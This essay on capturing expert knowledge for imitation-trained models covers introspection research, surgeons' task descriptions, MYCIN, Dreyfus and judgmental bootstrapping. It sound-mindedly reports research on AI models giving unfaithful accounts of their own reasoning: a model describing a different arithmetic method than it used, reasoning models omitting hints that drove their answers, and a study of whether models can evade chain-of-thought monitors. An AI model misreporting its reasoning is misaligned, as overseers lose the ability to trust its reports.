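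Experts can't rely on their own confidence to tell good intuitions from bad ones, since the two feel alike. Many are skilled at only part of their job. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Klein regards recognizing that a situation is new as one mark of real expertise, but experts need feedback to develop this ability. A triage nurse who never hears what became of the patients she sent to the waiting room has little chance to learn which mild coughs to worry about.

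Even experts can miss something large in front of them. In an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarizes, 24 experienced radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that show up as bright spots. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

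*Inattentional blindness in medicine* identifies five papers on the problem in radiology, some of which used unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. These papers help answer the objection that the radiologists were right to ignore the gorilla because it is not a medical finding. The gorilla result also fits the recognition model better than it may seem to, because expectations that make one kind of surprise stand out may make another easier to miss. The officer in the burning house was surprised by the fire he was already watching, whereas the radiologists were looking for small bright spots and the gorilla was dark.

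It would be unfair, then, to expect a model to be more vigilant than experts are. In the hypothetical hospital, the first three patients with the new disease might well see three different nurses. Each nurse would have seen only one patient with a mild cough, and nobody would notice anything odd until two of them happened to talk about it.

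## Can experts say why they do what they do?

A hospital could fill gaps in its record by having nurses type a reason beside every triage level. The record would include the patient's grey face and the nurse's uneasy feeling as well as the pulse. But this helps only if nurses know what led to their decisions and can put it into words, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people can do that.

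### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In their best-known experiment, they posed as consumer surveyors and asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

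The researchers had found the effect by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, and they weren't sure what caused it. Perhaps shoppers habitually wait to choose until they have seen everything.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, without consulting any memory of making it. In another of their studies, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers may have been reporting common sense about novels rather than anything they remembered.

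If nurses explain their decisions in this way, the reasons they give will be right only when the real cause is also the obvious one. The new column would then add little to what a model could learn from a triage textbook.

The experiments don't establish that the same is true of nurses. Nisbett and Wilson say they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and none of their participants was doing a job they had practiced for years. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists have misread the stocking experiment. It holds that the stockings' position influenced the shoppers' decision process but wasn't part of it, so shoppers could fail to notice that influence and still introspect accurately. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because unnoticed causes also shape the decisions that a model learns to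 copy.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought Nisbett and Wilson had asked the wrong questions. Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) argues that people can report what is in short-term memory, the small amount of information they are attending to at the moment. People who think aloud during a task voice this information, at most translating images into words, but explaining an action is an additional task that may require them to infer things they never attended to. Ericsson and Simon returned to this contrast in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998).

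Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review required information that participants never had. Some were about why a person had behaved differently from people in another experimental group, which participants could not answer by remembering their own thoughts. Other questions came so long after the task that the relevant thoughts had probably faded. People's reports match their behavior much better when they state their thinking during the task. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

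The two sides also read an older experiment differently. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards, which Nisbett and Wilson took as evidence against introspection. Ericsson and Simon point out that everybody who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the hint. The people who left it out had experienced the solution as a single step, so there may have been little for them to remember.

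*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to see whether voicing thoughts changes how people perform. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to accuracy compared with working in silence (a correlation of −0.03), although it tended to slow people down. Describing or explaining their thoughts did change people's performance, generally for the better. A nurse who has to justify every triage level she assigns might therefore do better triage, but her reasons would describe a somewhat different process from the one she uses when she works silently. The analysis did not test whether people's reports were complete.

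The bigger problem with experts' reports is that they are incomplete. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that as people practice, they stop attending to intermediate steps and so stop reporting them. In an experiment by Dean and Martin, many people who memorized pairs of items said they had used a linking item from an earlier list. People who practiced for ten extra rounds reported such links less often. Chess grandmasters who think aloud also tend not to mention the information that leads them straight to a move. Klein's fire officers made most of their decisions by recognition, and under the theory, reports of such decisions should be the least complete.

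Evidence about ordinary choices is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine respects, such as size and traffic, and then say how much weight they had given to each. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. The average correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, while a group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. When people chose between movies, the correlation was 0.57. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy were worse at judging the weights than the people who had made the choices, so the choosers weren't just applying common sense.

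This counts against the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson. But the screen listed all nine features, whereas a nurse may be responding to something she has never had a word for. The researchers had also told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Even in these favorable conditions, only 35% to 47% of participants correctly reported their overall method, such as whether they had used only one feature and ignored the rest.

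### What surgeons leave out

Researchers have used cognitive task analysis to measure how much experts omit when they describe their work. This family of methods identifies both the visible steps of a skilled performance and the judgments behind them. An analyst typically interviews several experts in detail, builds a full list of steps and decisions, and compares it with what an expert says unaided.

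For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had reputations as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Their commentary covered these shares of the list:

| | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
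|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The decisions included how hard one can push without injuring the patient, which a beginner would want to know. The percentages are rough, though. The procedure had no established standard, so the researchers built the list from interviews with the same three surgeons, and only one analyst interviewed them. Some items, such as removing polyps, also don't come up with every patient.

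Similar studies have found gaps of about the same size. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The experts omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they described 44% of the full list unprompted and 66% with prompting from a trained interviewer.

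Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged leg artery. Surgeons describing it unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview brought out many more of them, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so some of the improvement may have been due to that surgeon.

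Experts can also misdescribe what they do. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, Feldon (2010) compared psychology researchers' explanations of their work on simulated experiments with what they actually did, and found the explanations largely inaccurate. Errors were more frequent where the thinking was more abstract. Engineers who tried to build expert systems from specialists' rules had already encountered much the same difficulty.

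The knowledge that interviews do recover seems useful. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on cognitive task analysis had an advantage of about 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught this way would score higher than about 80% of the comparison group. But Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that each hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work to capture, which is too slow to cover every patient in a large hospital's records.

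### Going back to one incident

The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis that grew out of Klein's interviews with fire officers. Interviewers ask about one incident that the expert remembers and avoid general questions such as "How do you recognize a sick baby?", which invite a textbook answer. As with the fire officers, the expert usually tells the story without interruption, then answers questions about each decision point. The interviewer also asks what the expert expected to happen at each point, and ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a novice would have missed.

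Researchers have also used the method outside firefighting. For example, Pauley, Flin and colleagues used it with 24 senior surgeons, who recalled particular operations and picked out the important decisions in them (*Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, 2011).

The interviews can recover cues and expectations that a log of actions omits. The neonatal nurses at first couldn't say how they recognized infections, but they named many of the signs once they were talking about particular babies. Asking about a specific episode meets Ericsson and Simon's standard, but asking months or years later does not. Answers to the hypothetical questions can't be memories, since the expert never had those thoughts during the incident.

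It seems best to treat the explanations experts give in these interviews as hypotheses. If a nurse says that a change in a baby's skin color alarmed her, researchers can check whether that change predicts infection in other babies. They can't as easily check whether it was what alarmed her. For training a model, whether the cue predicts infection may matter more, because a predictive cue is worth recording even if the nurse was wrong about what alarmed her.

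### Models that learn the explanation separately

Suppose the hospital goes ahead and trains a model to write a nurse's reason and then choose a level. For each patient, behavioral cloning would try to reduce the sum of two terms:

loss = −log p(reason | situation) − log p(level | situation, reason)

The model can reduce the first term by learning what nurses tend to write about such patients, and the second by learning which levels go with which vital signs. The formula allows the level to depend on the reason but doesn't require it.

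Training a model on experts' written reasons can teach it to make up observations. Three of the ten patients with identical readings were grey in the face, and the nurses now write that down. From these notes, the model can learn that "grey in the face" goes with level 2. But when a new patient arrives with the same readings, the model has to produce the reason itself, and it has no camera. If it samples from the probabilities it has learned, it will describe about 30% of such patients as grey, whatever they look like. The hospital would do better to add skin color to the form.

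A language model's explanation of how it did a task can differ from how it actually did it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

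Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums in a single step. The schoolbook method it described is a valid way to add, but not the one it used, much as the students drew on common sense about novels rather than a memory of reading one. The tracing method captures only part of a network's activity, and the case doesn't isolate imitation because the model had received further training after imitating text. It does show that correct answers and a correct-sounding account of them can come from different mechanisms in one model.

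Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like thinking aloud. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular option. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Outcome training at first made the reasoning more faithful, but faithfulness leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

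This resembles the stocking experiment, with the hint in place of the right-hand position, and a version of Ericsson and Simon's reply applies. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints harder, so that models had to work through several steps to use them, and those steps generally appeared in the written reasoning. Written reasoning therefore seems more trustworthy when a model needs it to reach the answer. Triage from a short form may not require it, since the South Korean models assigned levels without writing anything.

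## Why was expert knowledge so hard to write down as rules?

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried to turn what experts told them into expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The engineer interviewed a specialist, learned the field's vocabulary, wrote rules, ran them on cases and took the mistakes back to the specialist. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that this method assumed the knowledge already existed and that engineers could find an expert able to put it into words.

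Some of the programs built with this method gave very good advice, even though experts can leave out a lot when they describe their work, as surgeons do when they describe an operation.

### One rule in MYCIN

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they rely on what they know about the patient. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, gives a simplified version of MYCIN's rule 543, which has four conditions:

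1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about its cause.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four conditions hold, the rule suggests *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.4, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with 0.2 and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with 0.1. Each number measures how strongly the evidence supports that organism, with 1 meaning certainty. The numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.

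MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To decide which organisms to treat, it went through the rules that could be used to draw conclusions about them and checked each rule's conditions in order. It settled conditions with other rules where it could and otherwise asked the doctor. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defenses), and the doctor answered no. MYCIN then used one rule to conclude that the patient's immune system was not suppressed and another to conclude that the patient had not received steroids, so rule 543 did not apply.

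Several rules could support the same organism. A rule about adult alcoholics, for example, gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.2. If an alcoholic patient was also taking steroids, MYCIN closed a fifth of the gap between 0.4 and 1:

0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52

This reasoning is simple, and most of the work was in getting the rules. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had already seen this with DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. Such a program's performance depended mainly on how much specialist knowledge it contained, and much less on its method of reasoning. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) therefore identified acquiring knowledge as the bottleneck. The knowledge had to pass from the specialist to the engineer and then into the program, often one rule at a time.

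### MYCIN against the specialists

Once the rules were in place, they could match expert advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital and wrote a detailed summary of each. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs for all ten. To these recommendations the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then judged them all without knowing who had made them or that one came from a program.

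| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which a treatable organism was missed |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Treating doctors | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average | 2 of 50 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

The evaluation covered only ten cases. It is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The best faculty member scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN's 65%. MYCIN's score is not as bad as it sounds, because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight judges chose penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

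The test left out the part of a doctor's job where they examine the patient and decide which findings to write down. Somebody else had already done that, and everybody worked from the same written summary.

### The rule about tetracycline

MYCIN's success suggested that its rules could also be used to teach medical students. Clancey helped build GUIDON, a tutoring program that used them, and was surprised by how little it could explain. When MYCIN asked a doctor a question, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that needed the answer. But a student wants to know why the rule is true, and MYCIN didn't contain that information.

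Clancey's best-known example is a short rule: if the patient is under eight, don't prescribe tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. The rule exists because tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, which people don't want. But it links the patient's age directly to the drug and leaves out all the steps between.

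The missing steps don't matter for an ordinary child with an ordinary infection. But suppose a six-year-old is dying and tetracycline is the only suitable drug available. A doctor who knows the rule is there to protect teeth can see that they matter much less than the child's life, and can deliberately break the rule. MYCIN could not make this comparison because its rule didn't mention teeth. An engineer could add an exception for dying children, but a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can work out exceptions nobody has listed, and can also be wary of a new drug that binds to bone in the same way.

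Clancey's other example is a real outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*. People normally caught it by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley, but newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. A human expert can make sense of this because the organism only has to reach the patient, and travel is just the usual way that happens. MYCIN could not have diagnosed these cases from its rules.

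Some of the missing knowledge was implicit in how the rules were written. The rule about alcoholics first checks that the patient is over 17. Its writers assumed that children aren't alcoholics and added the check to avoid a pointless question, though it looks like a medical criterion. The order of the conditions also determined which questions MYCIN asked first, and MYCIN couldn't explain that order either. When Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the rules to make this structure explicit, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what the rules were for.

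Doctors don't usually think about the reasons behind their rules. When researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave slow and tentative answers. Clancey's explanation is that the steps behind a rule stay the same from patient to patient, so nobody needs to go through them. This also makes them easy for an interviewer to miss. However, MYCIN's developers thought the program performed well without the reasons, and Clancey did not measure how often exceptional cases arise.

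### Dreyfus and the rules that experts no longer use

Hubert Dreyfus thought that the engineers had misunderstood what experts know. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages in learning a skill, using driving as one of their examples:

- A novice follows rules that ignore the context, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
- An advanced beginner has enough experience to use cues that no rule defines, such as the sound of the engine.
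- A competent performer organizes the details by consciously choosing a goal and a plan.
- A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do.
- An expert usually sees both what matters and what to do.

According to Dreyfus, an expert responds to the whole situation, drawing on long experience of similar ones. When an interviewer presses her for rules, she has to fall back on those she learned as a beginner. Feigenbaum worked on the assumption that experts still use rules but have trouble retrieving them, so better interviewing should produce better programs. If Dreyfus was right, experts give interviewers rules they no longer use, and a program built from those rules should be competent at best.

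He also made a more general argument about relevance in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Almost any fact can matter in some situation, and a program can't consider them all. Programmers might add rules about which facts matter in which type of situation, but the program must then recognize the type, which again depends on picking out the relevant facts, and so on. (Ryle's regress has the same structure.) In the *Coccidioides* outbreak, for example, wind direction mattered, but no sensible person would have put it on a list of questions for meningitis patients. Dreyfus believed that people escape the regress because they have bodies and needs and have grown up among other people, so what matters stands out to them without a rule.

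In the MYCIN evaluation, rules did as well as specialists on hard cases, which is evidence against Dreyfus's claim about the limits of rules. The evaluation is much weaker evidence about whether rules can identify which facts are relevant, because whoever wrote the case summaries had already done most of that selection.

### What psychologists made of the stages

Gobet and Chassy (2009), in *Expertise and Intuition*, agree with Dreyfus that expert intuition is real. In one study they cite, a chess grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problem positions within ten seconds, compared with less than 5% for a weak club player. But they think the evidence conflicts with much of his account. They find little support for separate stages of skill, because people can be expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfus brothers accepted that skill varies, but this makes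 it hard to say what stage a person is in. Expertise also doesn't always move from abstract rules to concrete situations. Physicists solve problems using deep principles, while beginners rely on surface features.

Gobet and Chassy's other main objection is that Dreyfus underestimated deliberate thought. The Dreyfus brothers described a chess master who played well while adding up numbers read aloud to him. Gobet and Chassy note that the brothers gave too little detail for anyone to evaluate this demonstration, and that well-controlled experiments found that a demanding second task made players' moves substantially worse. Dreyfus had also held that programs that only search through possible moves could not reach expert level in games as complex as chess, but Deep Blue did so when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

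Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) replied to a later version of the criticism by pointing to a qualification in the original claim, that experts don't make decisions "when things are proceeding normally". Gobet (2018) insisted that his short description of the model had been fair. The qualification makes the claim fit Klein's fire officers quite well, but it also makes the theory less useful for understanding how experts adapt, because the theory gives a distinctive account of normal situations and leaves much of the rest to ordinary analysis.

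Gobet and Chassy also discuss Herbert Simon's rival explanation, that experts learn a very large number of patterns, each with an action attached, and that intuition consists of recognizing one of them. These pairs resemble an expert system's rules, so if Simon was right, expert knowledge could in principle be written down. But an interviewer would still have no hope of getting it all from the expert, who learned the patterns by seeing thousands of cases and recognizes them without noticing how. The bottleneck alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

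### Adding exceptions one case at a time

Experts are often better at spotting a mistake than at stating the knowledge that would have prevented it. The University of Texas at Austin's *Interaction with Expert* describes a program that was given the case of a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever and heart symptoms. It rated lung cancer as the most likely diagnosis, with a certainty of 0.81. The physician agreed that the symptoms fit but said that nobody would expect lung cancer in a patient so young. The engineers added rules about age only after this objection.

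Paul Compton and Bob Jansen saw many corrections of this kind while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an Australian expert system that added comments to patients' laboratory reports for their family doctors. In *Diabetes expert systems* (1990), they concluded that experts never report how they reach a decision but instead justify why it is correct. The justification is accurate and adequate in the context where the expert gives it, but problems arise when an engineer turns it into a general rule. "Never" seems too strong, because people who think aloud can report some of their steps. But the lung cancer case fits their account well. The physician had no reason to mention the patient's age until someone proposed a diagnosis that it ruled out.

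They responded with a method called ripple-down rules, which asks experts only for what they seem to do well. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains it with animals. Suppose a system has one rule, that an animal that croaks is a frog, and has stored the frog that prompted the rule. Then a toad arrives:

1. The toad croaks, so the system concludes that it is a frog.
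2. The expert rejects this and enters "toad".
3. The system asks for a feature that distinguishes this animal from the stored frog. The expert might choose its short back legs.
4. The system attaches an exception to the frog rule: if the animal croaks and has short back legs, it is a toad. It stores the toad alongside the new rule.

The original rule stays in place, and the stored frog is still classified correctly because the exception doesn't apply to it. The expert only has to say why this animal isn't a frog, without defining what a frog is. Experts could do this during their normal work, with little help from an engineer, and Richards reports that the method was commercially successful.

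The same procedure could handle tetracycline. The first time the system ruled out the drug for a dying child, a doctor would overrule it and cite the severity of the infection as what set the case apart. But the system would still contain nothing about teeth, and every unforeseen exception would need its own correction. The procedure also depends on an expert noticing the mistake. In terms of the four abilities, the system gets steadily better at ordinary cases, while people do the noticing and revising.

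Engineers also cannot avoid the wait by asking experts about every possible case in advance. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* notes that there are far too many combinations of data to ask about, that most of them may never occur, and that experts' answers become rather speculative outside their experience.

### How Dreyfus's critique looks now

Behavioral cloning avoids the bottleneck because it learns from experts' decisions without anyone having to turn them into rules. Its success partly supports Dreyfus, since researchers made a great deal of progress once they stopped asking experts for rules and let programs learn from examples, as he said people do. But Simon's theory also predicts this, so it doesn't show that experts perceive situations as wholes.

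Dreyfus was wrong about what a machine would need to learn. He considered neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, and wrote in 1992 that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". Language models have no bodies and no childhood, yet they can usually tell which facts matter to a question without being given a rule for it. His defenders can reply that the models learned from text by people who did have bodies and childhoods, and that may well be why the text is so useful. But if so, a machine can still acquire much of this sense of relevance secondhand, which his argument seemed to rule out.

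Simpler models still have the relevance problem. A triage model that reads only a short form can't learn that the wind matters, because its designers decided what was relevant when they chose the form's fields. A language model can at least take the wind into account if somebody mentions it.

Learning from examples does not by itself supply the reasons that Clancey found missing. A model trained only on a hospital's prescriptions would learn to avoid tetracycline for children under eight, because they hardly ever get it, but the prescriptions, like MYCIN's rule, don't mention the drug's effect on teeth. A language model has probably been trained on a textbook that describes this effect, which is an advantage if it uses that knowledge when it recommends a drug. MYCIN had the advantage that a doctor who disagreed with its advice could find the rule responsible and ask an engineer to change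 it, whereas a trained network usually has no single rule responsible for its advice.

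## Can a copy perform better than the expert it copies?

A model trained only on an expert's decisions can be more accurate than the expert, even though it also learns from the expert's mistakes. Psychologists showed this around 1970 with models so simple that one can calculate where the improvement comes from and what the model loses.

### A formula for each clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians used each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic (out of touch with reality) rather than neurotic (troubled by anxiety, for example, but still in touch with reality). Goldberg also had the patients' actual diagnoses.

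Goldberg used linear regression to model each clinician as a formula that multiplied each of the 11 scores by a fixed weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that brought the totals closest to that clinician's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. Yet 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

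The improvement was small but surprising, because many psychologists believed that reading this questionnaire well meant recognizing patterns among the scores that a weighted sum can't represent. The researcher who collected the data had picked the task partly for that reason. The result also held for new patients. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

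His explanation was that clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they don't always give the same rating to the same scores, while a formula does. In this method, which psychologists call judgmental bootstrapping, they fit a model to a judge's past decisions and then use the model in the judge's place. It is behavioral cloning with a very simple model. Robyn Dawes tried it in 1971 on a graduate admissions committee, using 111 decisions and four facts about each applicant. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that the model's correlation with the faculty's later ratings of the students was 0.06 higher than the committee's. Engineers who later cloned pilots in a flight simulator saw a similar clean-up effect.

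### The lens model equation

Psychologists analyze such results with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed. A judge can't observe the truth directly and has to infer it from cues, rather as if looking at it through a lens. Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cues, one to predict the truth and the other to predict the judge's judgments. An equation then connects the two:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

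- Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Re is the predictability of the task, meaning how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the truth.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, meaning how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judgments.
- G is the correlation between the two sums. It is high if the judge gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
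- C is the correlation between the errors of the two sums.

Suppose the first sum underestimates how sick a patient is, and the nurse rates her as more urgent than the second sum predicts. If this happens regularly, C is positive and the nurse is responding to something real that the sums leave out. It might be a cue missing from the list, such as slurred speech, or a meaningful combination of listed cues. Using such knowledge also lowers Rs, so a judge with a low Rs isn't necessarily careless.

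When the formula replaces the judge, Rs becomes 1 because the formula always matches its own predictions. The second half of the equation is then zero, and achievement is G × Re. Compared with the judge, the formula gains G × Re × (1 − the judge's Rs) by being consistent and loses everything C contributed.

For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. Consistency therefore raised the formula's accuracy relative to the clinician's by about 0.072, and the lost knowledge lowered it by about 0.046, for a net improvement of almost 0.03. The formula was more accurate even though it lacked some of the clinician's valid knowledge.

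Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, so the formula had less to remove, and it still lost the knowledge that C measures.

In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, people learned to judge objects by size, shape and color under an artificial rule in which the effect of one feature depended on the others. By the end of training, one participant's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones. A weighted sum fitted to those answers reached 0.89, although it lost the interaction between the features, which no weighted sum can express.

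### When the expert knows more than the formula

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' mean achievement was 0.55, while formulas based on their judgments would have reached 0.64. On average, G was 0.81, Re 0.79 and Rs 0.80. With these values, one can work out how large C must be for a judge to do better than the formula:

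1. Consistency is worth 0.81 × 0.79 × (1 − 0.80), or about 0.128, to the formula.
2. The lost knowledge costs it C × √(1 − 0.79²) × √(1 − 0.80²), or about 0.368 × C.
3. The two are equal when C is 0.128 / 0.368, or about 0.35.

The average C was only 0.05, so the formula usually clearly outperforms the judge. But C averaged 0.03 in tasks where researchers gave the judges the cues and 0.13 where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take this difference to mean that the judges were using information the researchers had left out of their formulas. C was also higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03). The formulas outperformed the novices by 0.11 but the experts by only 0.01.

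The overall averages probably make formulas look better than they would in a hospital. Many of the experimental papers gave no value for C, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero. They also calculated the formulas' accuracy from the equation instead of testing the formulas on new cases. About four-fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks, and most of the 259 had only two or three cues, which leaves a judge little else to know. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a revised set of studies, with 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little from these.

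Kaufmann and Wittmann considered only tasks that resembled real decisions and in which the judges got no feedback as they went along. They report that the formula was more accurate in 42 of 52 tasks, but this seems to include ties. The values they list put it ahead in 35 tasks, level in 6 and behind in 11. Its average lead was 0.07, and this varied by field and expertise:

| Field | Lead over experts | Lead over novices |
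|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.01 | one task only |
| Business | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Education | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Psychology | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Other | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| All fields | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The figure of 0.29 depends heavily on one study of eight students. In the medical studies, most judges worked from written profiles of patients, but three pathologists examined real biopsy slides to judge how severe each patient's Hodgkin's disease was. The formula did slightly worse than the pathologists, by 0.01.

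The table suggests that experts have more knowledge to lose than novices, as Karelaia and Hogarth also found, but this is uncertain. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and other distortions, the formula's lead was 0.22 over experts and 0.17 over novices. They took the corrections from an earlier analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* left out C because it is usually small, so we can learn little from the corrections about the knowledge that the formulas lost. Only one study compared experts and novices on the same tasks. Two experts and two novices forecast temperature and rainfall, and on average the formulas did exactly as well as the forecasters.

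### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A neural network can copy an expert more closely than a weighted sum can, because it can also learn combinations of cues. Networks can still outperform the people they imitate, for much the same reason that a weighted sum can. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on written records of chess games from Lichess. Each network's training games came only from players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the record, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each network by having it play the chess program Stockfish.

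The results depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a network turns its probabilities into moves. At a temperature of 1, the network picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. At that setting, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

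Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy playing at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best player, assuming that every player contributes equally to the record in every position. Such a copy plays like a player drawn at random from the group, so its expected result is the group's average, which can't be higher than the best member's.

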